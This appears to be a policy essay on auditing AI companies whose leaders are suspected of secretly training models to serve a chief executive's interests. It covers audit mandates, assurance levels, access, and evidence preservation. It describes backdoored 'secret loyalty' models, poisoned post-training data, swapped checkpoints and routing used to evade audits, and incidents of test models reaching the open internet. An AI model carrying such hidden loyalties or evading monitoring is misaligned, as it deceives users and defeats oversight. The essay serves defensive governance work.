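The company can also narrow the audit by proposing an easy question. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Without such claims, somebody has to decide what the auditor will test. The company might propose testing whether the model follows its published specification on a particular set of 500 prompts. That question has a clear answer, but a model whose loyalty to the chief executive activates only under narrow conditions could still pass.

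Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that there is a low risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would presumably include a secret loyalty. According to the table of contents, the discussion of that claim is confined to page 65, while the discussion of whether training produced severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed takes about twelve pages. This may be a sensible allocation for a general report on catastrophic risk, but an auditor whose mandate is to review the report would inherit it.

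Confidentiality terms can isolate an investigator. In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of Rein's colleagues could read even a redacted version. Those terms keep useful information from attackers in a security test, but in an investigation of executives, the suspects would know more than the investigator's own colleagues, and the investigator would have few people to check a suspicion with.

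Finally, a company can decide what the public reads. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers learned how close that estimate was to two only because an outsider had read the private version and could write about it.

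### Mistaking a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that an auditor reaches by judging the whole from a part or a simplified version of it. They say that risk arises from the interaction of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. A mandate can leave out digital systems, hardware, governance or unreleased models, and each omission would hide a different kind of secret loyalty.

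A mandate might cover the model's weights but not the software around them. The auditor could then test the model thoroughly and correctly find no bias, while a filter in the product sends questions about the chief executive's business rivals to a second model that an engineer has trained to disparage those rivals. Customers would be wrong to assume the auditor's finding applies to the product.

A mandate that ignores hardware might limit the auditor to the training runs that the company declares. The auditor could check all of them and find nothing wrong, even though an engineer acting for the executive had rented a few machines elsewhere, trained the loyalty into a copy of the model and put the altered weights into service. Because post-training can need very little computing power, even an honest account of how the main data centre's capacity was used might not reveal the extra run.

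An auditor who examines a company's governance rules but not the people who apply them can reach the wrong conclusion. For example, a company may require two signatures for each change to its post-training data, and the auditor may confirm that every change has both. But if the two signatories report to the chief executive, and the chief executive asked them to approve a batch without reading it, that batch will still have both signatures.

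The fourth omission is models that only the staff use. An audit of the public chatbot would miss a loyal coding model inside the company. That model could be more useful to a principal than the chatbot, since it might help write the training data and tests for its successors. The next release of the chatbot could then be loyal even if the current one is not.

To avoid these errors, the mandate should direct the auditor to determine whether anyone has caused any of the company's models or products to advance an undisclosed interest. The auditor can then decide which components to examine. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, and to adjust the scope as issues emerge, instead of validating an approach the company has already chosen.

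Companies can reasonably object that an audit of everything would be very expensive, take too long and expose trade secrets unrelated to the suspicion. A court would probably reject such a demand as a fishing expedition. A mandate can address most of these problems by stating the grounds for suspicion and an initial list of models and people, while letting the auditor go beyond the list when the evidence points elsewhere.

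### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an auditor can achieve at the company's invitation, but none of that work concerned executive misconduct.

In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of the part of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it, so it relied partly on its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, a small error that an outsider could hardly have found from the published summary alone.

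In October, METR reviewed a more serious claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

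Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because its models could not yet do enough damage. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

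The reviewers were candid even though the company could have silenced them. Their work would still be of limited use against a suspected executive. They read only material from a document that Anthropic had written, which makes it a long management representation. And a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be capable of tilting its advice in somebody's favour.

Anthropic changed the terms that month, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like that of employees and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports, but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It can no longer veto publication of the risk analysis, according to Akinai's report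 for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

A longer METR study, which began in August and ended two weeks after that announcement, shows why redaction rights still matter. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up research there, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them, and it published a table of what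 it could and could not discuss.

During the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about that split. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the change, and there is no sign that Anthropic had something to hide. But a company under suspicion could cancel an awkward check in the same way, and nobody outside would know unless the auditor had the right to mention it. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

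*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems too harsh as a judgement on METR's work in general, since METR has told the public several things that Anthropic's own reports did not. But the argument is right about an audit of the company's leaders, because they would decide whether to revoke the auditor's access when it was close to finding evidence against them.

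### Three weeks inside OpenAI

An auditor of executives would want the kind of access that OpenAI gave two outsiders in 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, tested OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. They could read the internal codebase, the documentation and the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

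The mandate suited the audit's purpose. It covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July and left out changes that OpenAI was already making. The main questions were how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. The suspects were the agents, so it made sense to send the 61-page report to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. If the suspects were managers, an auditor would want the same engineers to say who can change the monitor's instructions, who sees its alerts first and whose requests nobody questions, and would have to send the report to somebody else.

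### A law firm's review of a chief executive

The best-known outside review of an AI company's leader is WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, which did not concern a model. In December 2023, a special committee of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm to review the events around the dismissal and the removal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and current executives.

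OpenAI announced the outcome on 8 March 2024 in a short summary on its website. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board. It reported that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the underlying report, the evidence or a list of witnesses. On the same day, it announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

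Conduct that does not *require* a board to dismiss a chief executive may still give it good reason to, and WilmerHale found that the board had been entitled to act. The summary also reported that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. A reader could easily mistake this finding about the directors' motives for a finding that OpenAI's safety practices were sound. Both of WilmerHale's findings may be accurate, but they answer the questions the committee asked, and outsiders cannot tell without the full report what WilmerHale learned about anything else.

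### Who can make the company comply

A contract is the quickest way to get access, but also the easiest for the company to escape. If managers lock the auditor out, the auditor can sue, but it is hard to prove damages from an audit that never happened. A contract also binds only the parties to it, so a former engineer or a cloud provider can decline to help.

A board resolution has more force within the company. Directors can order every employee, including the chief executive, to cooperate, and discipline those who refuse. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, each director also has a legal right to inspect the company's records for purposes reasonably related to their role as a director. But the board can repeal its resolution at the next meeting. A resolution is strongest when the board also approves a contract giving the auditor rights that a later board cannot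 cancel without publicity.

Courts can punish disobedience as contempt, but someone must first bring a claim supported by some evidence. A shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records after showing a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. But the state amended its law in 2025 to limit most of these inspections to formal materials such as board minutes and papers, which are unlikely to mention an executive's plan for a secretly loyal model. A full lawsuit allows much wider demands for documents and testimony, but it can take years.

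A regulator does not have to wait for anyone to sue, but its powers depend on the details of its statute.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act probably gives a regulator the broadest powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those behind all the leading chatbots. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access, by a stated deadline, through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its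 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers must keep technical documentation that describes, among other things, the training process, the main design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for". If the Commission asked for this documentation, a company that had secretly trained its model to favour the chief executive would have to disclose the loyalty or give a false answer. It could be fined for the false answer even if nobody could prove that the loyalty had caused harm.

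The Commission's powers also have gaps. Articles 91 and 92 deal with information and models, and neither provides for compulsory interviews with engineers or a search of the offices. The fines fall on the company, so an executive who controls it may regard them as a business expense. The Commission would also need some reason to look at a particular model, and a well-hidden secret loyalty gives it little reason to do so.

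The Commission has made little visible use of these powers so far, and there appears to be no public record of it compelling access to a model under Article 92. Nobody knows yet how quickly it could get that access from a developer determined to resist.

### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws require developers to describe outside assessments but do not require an audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and reports of safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed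 it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to the Californian law.

SB 53 has a useful rule about secrecy. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who gets a court order during that time could therefore request the full text.

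On paper, voluntary promises go further than these statutes. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But that pledge does not specify what the auditors may see.

### Five clauses

The following clauses could go in a contract, a board resolution or an order. They would be most secure in an order, which the company could not renegotiate.

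> The auditor selects the models, checkpoints, records and staff to examine, from complete inventories that the company supplies.

A company can miss evidence even when it searches in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had reached the open internet, and reported three incidents. The AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

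An outsider's request exposed this gap almost by accident. Anthropic had decided to disclose the incidents, so it had good reason to find them. If the person choosing the sample had wanted to hide something, the auditor would have needed to choose the sample instead. The auditor should also be able to draw samples without notice, so that nobody has time to alter them.

> The auditor may extend the audit to any system, period, contractor or person that the evidence makes relevant, by giving written notice and reasons.

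OpenAI let METR return twice to look at more data on the Hugging Face attack, but METR needed an invitation. Under this clause, the auditor could extend the audit by giving notice and a reason. The company should be able to object to the body that ordered the audit, for example because an extension would expose customers' private data, and that body can limit the total cost. Ideally, the notice should go to a lawyer or director outside the suspects' chain of command, because anyone who reads it will see what the auditor has begun to suspect.

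> The company grants each request within three working days or objects in writing. The appointing body rules on the objection within five more working days. If it does not rule in time, the auditor gets access.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, and copying a huge dataset may take longer than three days. The default is the important part, because without one a company can win a dispute by prolonging it until the auditor's budget or term runs out. The company must also preserve the disputed material while it argues, because evidence can be destroyed quickly, as it was when Arthur Andersen's Enron team did its shredding in less than three weeks.

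> The auditor reports only to a named recipient who is not under suspicion. Nobody whom the evidence may implicate sees drafts, interview notes or requests for records.

The mandate should name a second recipient for the report in case the first is implicated. An investigation that starts with a chief technology officer could lead to the director who commissioned it. A suspect also deserves a chance to answer before the auditor publishes an accusation. The auditor can put the specific allegations to the suspect near the end, after copying the records and speaking to the witnesses, and include the reply in the report. This would preserve the right to correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the company's executives would no longer automatically receive the full report.

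> The published report lists every refusal, delay, redaction and withdrawn permission, with its date, what the auditor had requested and the company's reason.

METR already does part of this. Its four-company report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A fuller list would also cover checks that the company cancelled and people it would not make available, so that readers could take those refusals into account.

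Some entries will be hard to write, because describing the missing evidence may reveal the secret. METR had this difficulty with several of Anthropic's redactions. In such cases the auditor can publish the date of the refusal and the general type of record, and give the full entry to the court or regulator that ordered the audit.

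## Deciding which systems, records and people the auditor must reach

Even an auditor allowed to examine anything in the company cannot examine everything at once, and a company under suspicion will contest many requests. The auditor has to know which access matters most and how far to trust a result obtained without the rest. Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed guide, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

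### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues estimate costs only loosely. An auditor at one level of access also has everything from the levels below. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, and might include the probability a model gives each possible next word. Compute accounting means reconciling a company's computing capacity with its declared uses.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
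|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access to systems | Black-box access to several versions, with their raw reasoning and with safety filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company allocates computing power | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs and compute accounting | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; deployment settings |
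| Access to the organisation | Written representations, an organisation chart, a few key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | Short-notice inspections and interviews; full access for several independently chosen teams |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; brief attempts to defeat the safeguards | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer attacks; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Automated monitoring of models and computing; study of models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; attacks on the verification tools; rewards for whistleblowers |
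| Can detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs; material false statements | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Undeclared systems; any intentional concealment | Sophisticated fraud; long-running concealment; anything outside the sample | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several colluding parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
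| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the parts it shows are typical of the rest. An auditor who suspects the chief executive cannot make either assumption. Both levels are better suited to finding errors than fraud.

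AAL-3 comes closer, because the auditor may look anywhere and read internal messages. But the auditor still assumes that the monitoring works as intended, and the people who run it may take orders from a suspect. Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-3 conclusion is that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. But an executive could have a secret loyalty added in a run well below any threshold chosen with catastrophic risks in mind.

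Only AAL-4 is meant for a company that cheats whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control verification and think it might one day be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

An auditor working at a lower assurance level may still catch a guilty executive. The levels mostly describe how much confidence a clean result deserves, and an incriminating message found in a three-week audit is still evidence. Some parts of AAL-4, such as unannounced visits, a second audit team and rewards for whistleblowers, require only authority and money. An investigation can use them now, while the hardware checks are still being researched. These measures may work better when the suspects are a few leaders than in Brundage and colleagues' worst case, where the whole company is the adversary, because most of the staff had no part in the deception.

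### Has anyone tried the higher levels?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an audit, or of anything described as a pilot audit, at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues had called for early pilots of both.

The closest precedent is the work of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to embed. Outsiders with deep access can evidently still disagree with the company. After studying extensive non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

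OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them will put six people inside the company for four months to study the training, testing and internal use of models. They will work under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

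By the table's criteria, these arrangements look like AAL-2 with some features of AAL-3. A full AAL-3 audit would last for years, cover every model and let the auditor examine any decision. It would also need funding from outside the company, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work, so the higher levels may become practical sooner.

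None of these evaluators is looking for misconduct by executives. Apollo Research's team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with public reports at least quarterly. Its three priorities are the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' permissions, and model alignment.

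Full employee-level access would not be enough to investigate a chief executive, because ordinary employees cannot read the chief executive's messages. Anthropic aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. That is a good aim for most risks, but if a leader had arranged a secret loyalty, nearly everyone in the company would know as little about it as the evaluators.

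### Where the evidence of a covert change lies

The access an auditor needs depends on where somebody made the change. The table covers six places.

| Where the change is | Evidence it may leave | Who holds the evidence | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text that reaches the model; earlier versions; names of authors and approvers | Product engineers; the service that stores the company's code | The live prompt and its full change history |
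| Post-training data | The examples; instructions to the people who wrote them; invoices; upload records | The post-training team; data suppliers; the cloud storage provider | The complete data for the suspected period; suppliers' records |
| Reward signal | The standards for scoring answers; the grading software or model; logs of scores | The reinforcement learning team; firms that employ human raters | Grading code and instructions; training logs; permission to score answers again |
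| Data from another model | The generated text; the requests that produced it; the generating model | The team that produces synthetic data; operators of the research computers | The data's lineage; white-box access to the generating model |
| Swapped checkpoint | A mismatch between the approved file and the one in use; copying and release logs | Infrastructure staff; the cloud provider | The weights in service; saved checkpoints; storage logs |
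| Routing some users to a different model | Routing rules; a record of which model answered each request; differences between users' answers | The team that runs the live service; the cloud provider; users | Live settings and request records; test accounts that the company cannot recognise |

White-box access to the main model would not reveal a changed system prompt or routing rule, because neither alters that model's weights. Brundage and colleagues describe an innocent version of this problem, called configuration drift. A company may change its filters, tools or routing after an audit, perhaps only for some users or at certain times of day, and the auditor's conclusions then no longer apply to the product. An executive could make the same changes to evade the audit.

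A swapped checkpoint is easier to notice. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to check that customers get the same model the auditors tested. This check shows a mismatch, but the auditor needs the storage and release logs to identify who caused it.

For post-training data, the samples available at AAL-2 are a poor substitute for the complete set. If 200 examples in a million instil the loyalty, a random sample of 1,000 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them, and the auditor would still have to recognise what they had found. If the company picks the sample, it could leave those examples out altogether.

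Reading all the training data may not be enough when another model wrote it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites research in which one model passed behavioural traits to another through text that looked harmless. An auditor therefore has to examine the model that generated the text and find out who chose it.

Test accounts matter because a model's behaviour can depend on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behaved differently depending on the identity researchers gave the user, even when the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. An auditor who tests a model through an account marked as the auditor's may therefore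 not see what a customer would see, though the finding is not evidence that the models were loyal to anyone.

Much of the evidence in the table also exists outside the company. Cloud providers keep logs and bills, data suppliers keep the instructions they were given, and users keep the answers they received. An executive can order an employee to delete a file but can't order a supplier to do so, although a company that is a large customer can apply commercial pressure.

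### What to ask for, and in what order

An auditor investigating a company's leaders needs at least the following access, listed in order of priority in case the auditor cannot get all of it.

1. Change histories and access logs for prompts, training data, training code, weights and routing, copied from the cloud provider where possible.
2. Private conversations with the engineers who ran post-training, designed the reward signal, released the model or managed permissions, including contractors and people who have left.
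3. All post-training data and grading standards from the suspected period, and any models that generated data for it.
4. White-box access to the deployed weights and to checkpoints from before and after the suspected change.
5. The suspects' messages and decision records about the model.
6. The live prompts and routing rules, with test accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.
7. Records of all computing capacity, including rented machines, with the suppliers' bills to check them against.

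The auditor should get the logs first, because many systems delete them automatically and because the auditor can use them to work out which people, files and dates to ask about next. An executive may have altered the company's own copy, so a cloud provider's copy is better evidence.

Access to engineers matters more than access to data and weights because engineers can explain the records and point out what is missing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. He also argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. A team without a reinforcement learning specialist, for example, could have the grading code but be unable to tell an odd scoring rule from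 a normal one.

The weights rank fourth because a test for a secret loyalty is hard to design without knowing the principal or the activation condition, and the auditor might learn both from the data or a witness. Having several checkpoints helps a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. The auditor can also use earlier checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared. If Monday's checkpoint lacks it and Friday's has it, the auditor can concentrate on what the training team did that week.

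The suspects' messages come fifth, even though they could be the best evidence of intent. An executive who wants secrecy can give instructions in conversation, and a dispute over legally privileged messages could take months. The auditor should have the messages preserved at once and argue about reading them later.

This order suits a suspicion with few details. If customers have noticed that two accounts get different answers to the same question, the auditor should instead start with the live routing rules. If somebody has leaked an executive's message, the auditor should start with that conversation and the people in it.

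The list omits ordinary black-box access because an auditor can usually buy it. Black-box techniques also seldom detected the narrow secret loyalties studied in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite two auditing standards as precedents. But under those standards, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence should qualify the opinion or decline to give one, rather than presume that the missing evidence would count against the company.

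### The company's objections

Honest companies also have reasons to refuse some of these requests. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company cannot get the file back. After Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved external researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, attribute the leak to human and technical errors and weak protection.

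Trade secrets are harder to guard than files because an auditor can remember them. Training methods are among a developer's most valuable assets, and an auditor who moves from one developer to the next may pass on an idea without meaning to. Records of user requests may contain medical questions, legal documents and other people's names, and privacy law restricts who may read them. Export controls may also forbid a company to show some information to foreign nationals, which could exclude much of an international audit team.

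These objections apply most strongly to weights and training data. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high for access to weights, and the risk that somebody reconstructs the model's capabilities as high for access to training data. An interview about who approved a dataset, or a log of who copied a checkpoint, gives a thief far less. The auditor can therefore start with logs and interviews while the parties settle how to protect the weights and training data. The danger of stolen weights is not a relevant reason for a company to refuse an interview.

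### Letting auditors in securely

The simplest way to keep files from leaving the building is to have auditors work on the company's premises, using its devices, but the company can then watch them. An executive who could read the auditor's searches would know which datasets had attracted attention and which engineers were likely to be interviewed next. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests, which rules out an ordinary company laptop.

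Long stays also make auditors friendlier towards the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The risk seems lower in a short investigation than in a permanent posting, and friendly engineers may talk more freely. But the auditors should not report to or socialise with the people they are investigating.

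Clean teams are a better answer to worries about trade secrets. When one company considers buying another, a small group may study the target's confidential information while staying out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm could likewise show training methods only to a few people who agree not to work for rival developers for a fixed period. It could also choose people who may lawfully see export-controlled material. Fewer colleagues could then check the team's reasoning, so at least two people should see everything, and the body that ordered the audit should be able to inspect the team's notes.

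Protecting users' privacy often requires less secrecy than a company might suggest. To find out whether some users were getting a different model, an auditor mainly needs the time of each request, the type of account and the model that answered. The conversations themselves can stay sealed unless those records show something odd. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to make sure that the model writing the summaries was not the suspect model, or one trained on its output.

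Secure enclaves could protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted data, so the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the auditor's questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia's H100 chips with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small systems that no customer was using. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI describes a meeting it co-hosted in May 2026, where more than a hundred researchers and engineers discussed enclaves and other ways to get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights.

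Enclaves have two limitations in an investigation. First, if the company loads a clean checkpoint instead of the deployed one, the results will be correct for that checkpoint but won't apply to the deployed model, so somebody has to verify which model was loaded. Second, the two sides agree on the program beforehand, but an investigator often decides what to try next after seeing the last result. Enclaves are therefore more useful for repeating a known test on many models than for the initial search.

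A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has produced the most systematic treatment of access. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, and Google supported the work. They distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, then match seven types of access, such as reading weights or seeing training data, to the security risks of each. They rate the severity of each combination of access and risk, and list controls, including expiring passwords, security screening and logs of each session. They call the ratings indicative because they are partly based on expert judgement and some of the threats are hypothetical.

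This helps an auditor by turning a general objection into a specific one that a specific control may address. For instance, Hurel and colleagues rate permission to modify a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, partly because an intruder could plant a hidden behaviour or remove safeguards. An auditor needs to modify the model for some tests, but can do so on an isolated copy that no customer will use, so the changes cannot affect the product. The copy still needs protection from theft.

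The framework fits a leadership investigation badly in other ways. Hurel and colleagues designed it for evaluations that a developer welcomes, and excluded access by regulators and law enforcement. They treat the evaluator as a possible threat and make the developer solely responsible for every technical control and for reviewing patterns in the evaluator's queries. If executives were the suspects, their subordinates would read the auditor's questions and could shut off the auditor's account. Hurel and colleagues also list manipulation of models, including by insiders, among the main risks, but their table of controls has no entry for it.

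An auditor could keep most of the controls but change who operates them. A custodian answering to the court, regulator or other body that ordered the audit would hold the copied weights and data in a secure facility, issue the passwords and store the session logs. The company could ask the custodian to check everything that leaves the facility for weights and trade secrets, but the company would not see the auditor's questions. The facility would need security as good as the developer's, and expensive chips to run a frontier model. There appears to be no public example of a facility built for this purpose, so a regulator that expects to order such an audit should arrange one before a case arises.

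## Preserving records so that later changes show

Negotiations over access to weights and training data can take weeks, during which a suspect could destroy evidence. The auditor should therefore secure the records before reading them. The records' value as evidence will depend largely on what the company recorded, and who else held a copy, before anyone suspected its leaders.

### The first day

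A legal hold is an instruction to keep everything relevant to a dispute or investigation, even records the organisation would normally delete. Arthur Andersen's staff shredded Enron papers under their ordinary retention policy, so a hold should name the retention policies it suspends. Lawyers usually announce a hold in a memo to staff. When executives are the suspects, that memo would warn them, so the auditor should copy the records that are easiest to lose before anyone sends it.

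The auditor should start with cloud logs. By default, Google Cloud keeps most logs for only 30 days, and Amazon's cloud service shows customers the last 90 days of administrative activity. Amazon does not record who read or copied a particular stored file unless the customer has turned on that logging. The auditor should check these settings at once and turn on any missing logging.

An engineer with enough permissions can rewrite a code repository's history so that an embarrassing change seems never to have happened. The auditor should copy every branch and review comment, along with the hosting service's log, which may show the rewriting. The auditor also needs staff messages, records of which jobs ran on which machines, and transcripts of AI agents' work, since an executive may have given orders to an agent rather than to staff.

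Checkpoints are hard to copy because they are so large. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints would fill 81 terabytes, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The auditor can leave most checkpoints where they are, lock the storage and record a fingerprint of each file.

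The body that ordered the audit should then suspend the suspects' power to delete or alter these records, and do the same for administrators who report to them and AI agents that use their permissions. Some storage services offer a mode in which nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a file before a set date. Encryption keys need the same protection, because an encrypted file can't be read once its only key is deleted. An outside custodian can hold the master accounts while employees who are not under suspicion keep the service running.

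American law protects records best when a government is investigating. An agency can require a cloud provider to preserve a customer's records for 90 days, and can renew the request, without first going to court. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun. An auditor hired privately by the directors can't count on either rule, and may need the company's authorization to get anything from the provider.

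A hold can also intrude on the privacy of people outside the case. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An auditor investigating executives can usually write a narrower hold, because most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

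### Committing to a dataset in one value

A copy made on the first day of the audit shows what the records contained that day, so it won't reveal changes an executive had already made. To detect those, the auditor needs evidence that left the company's control before the records were changed.

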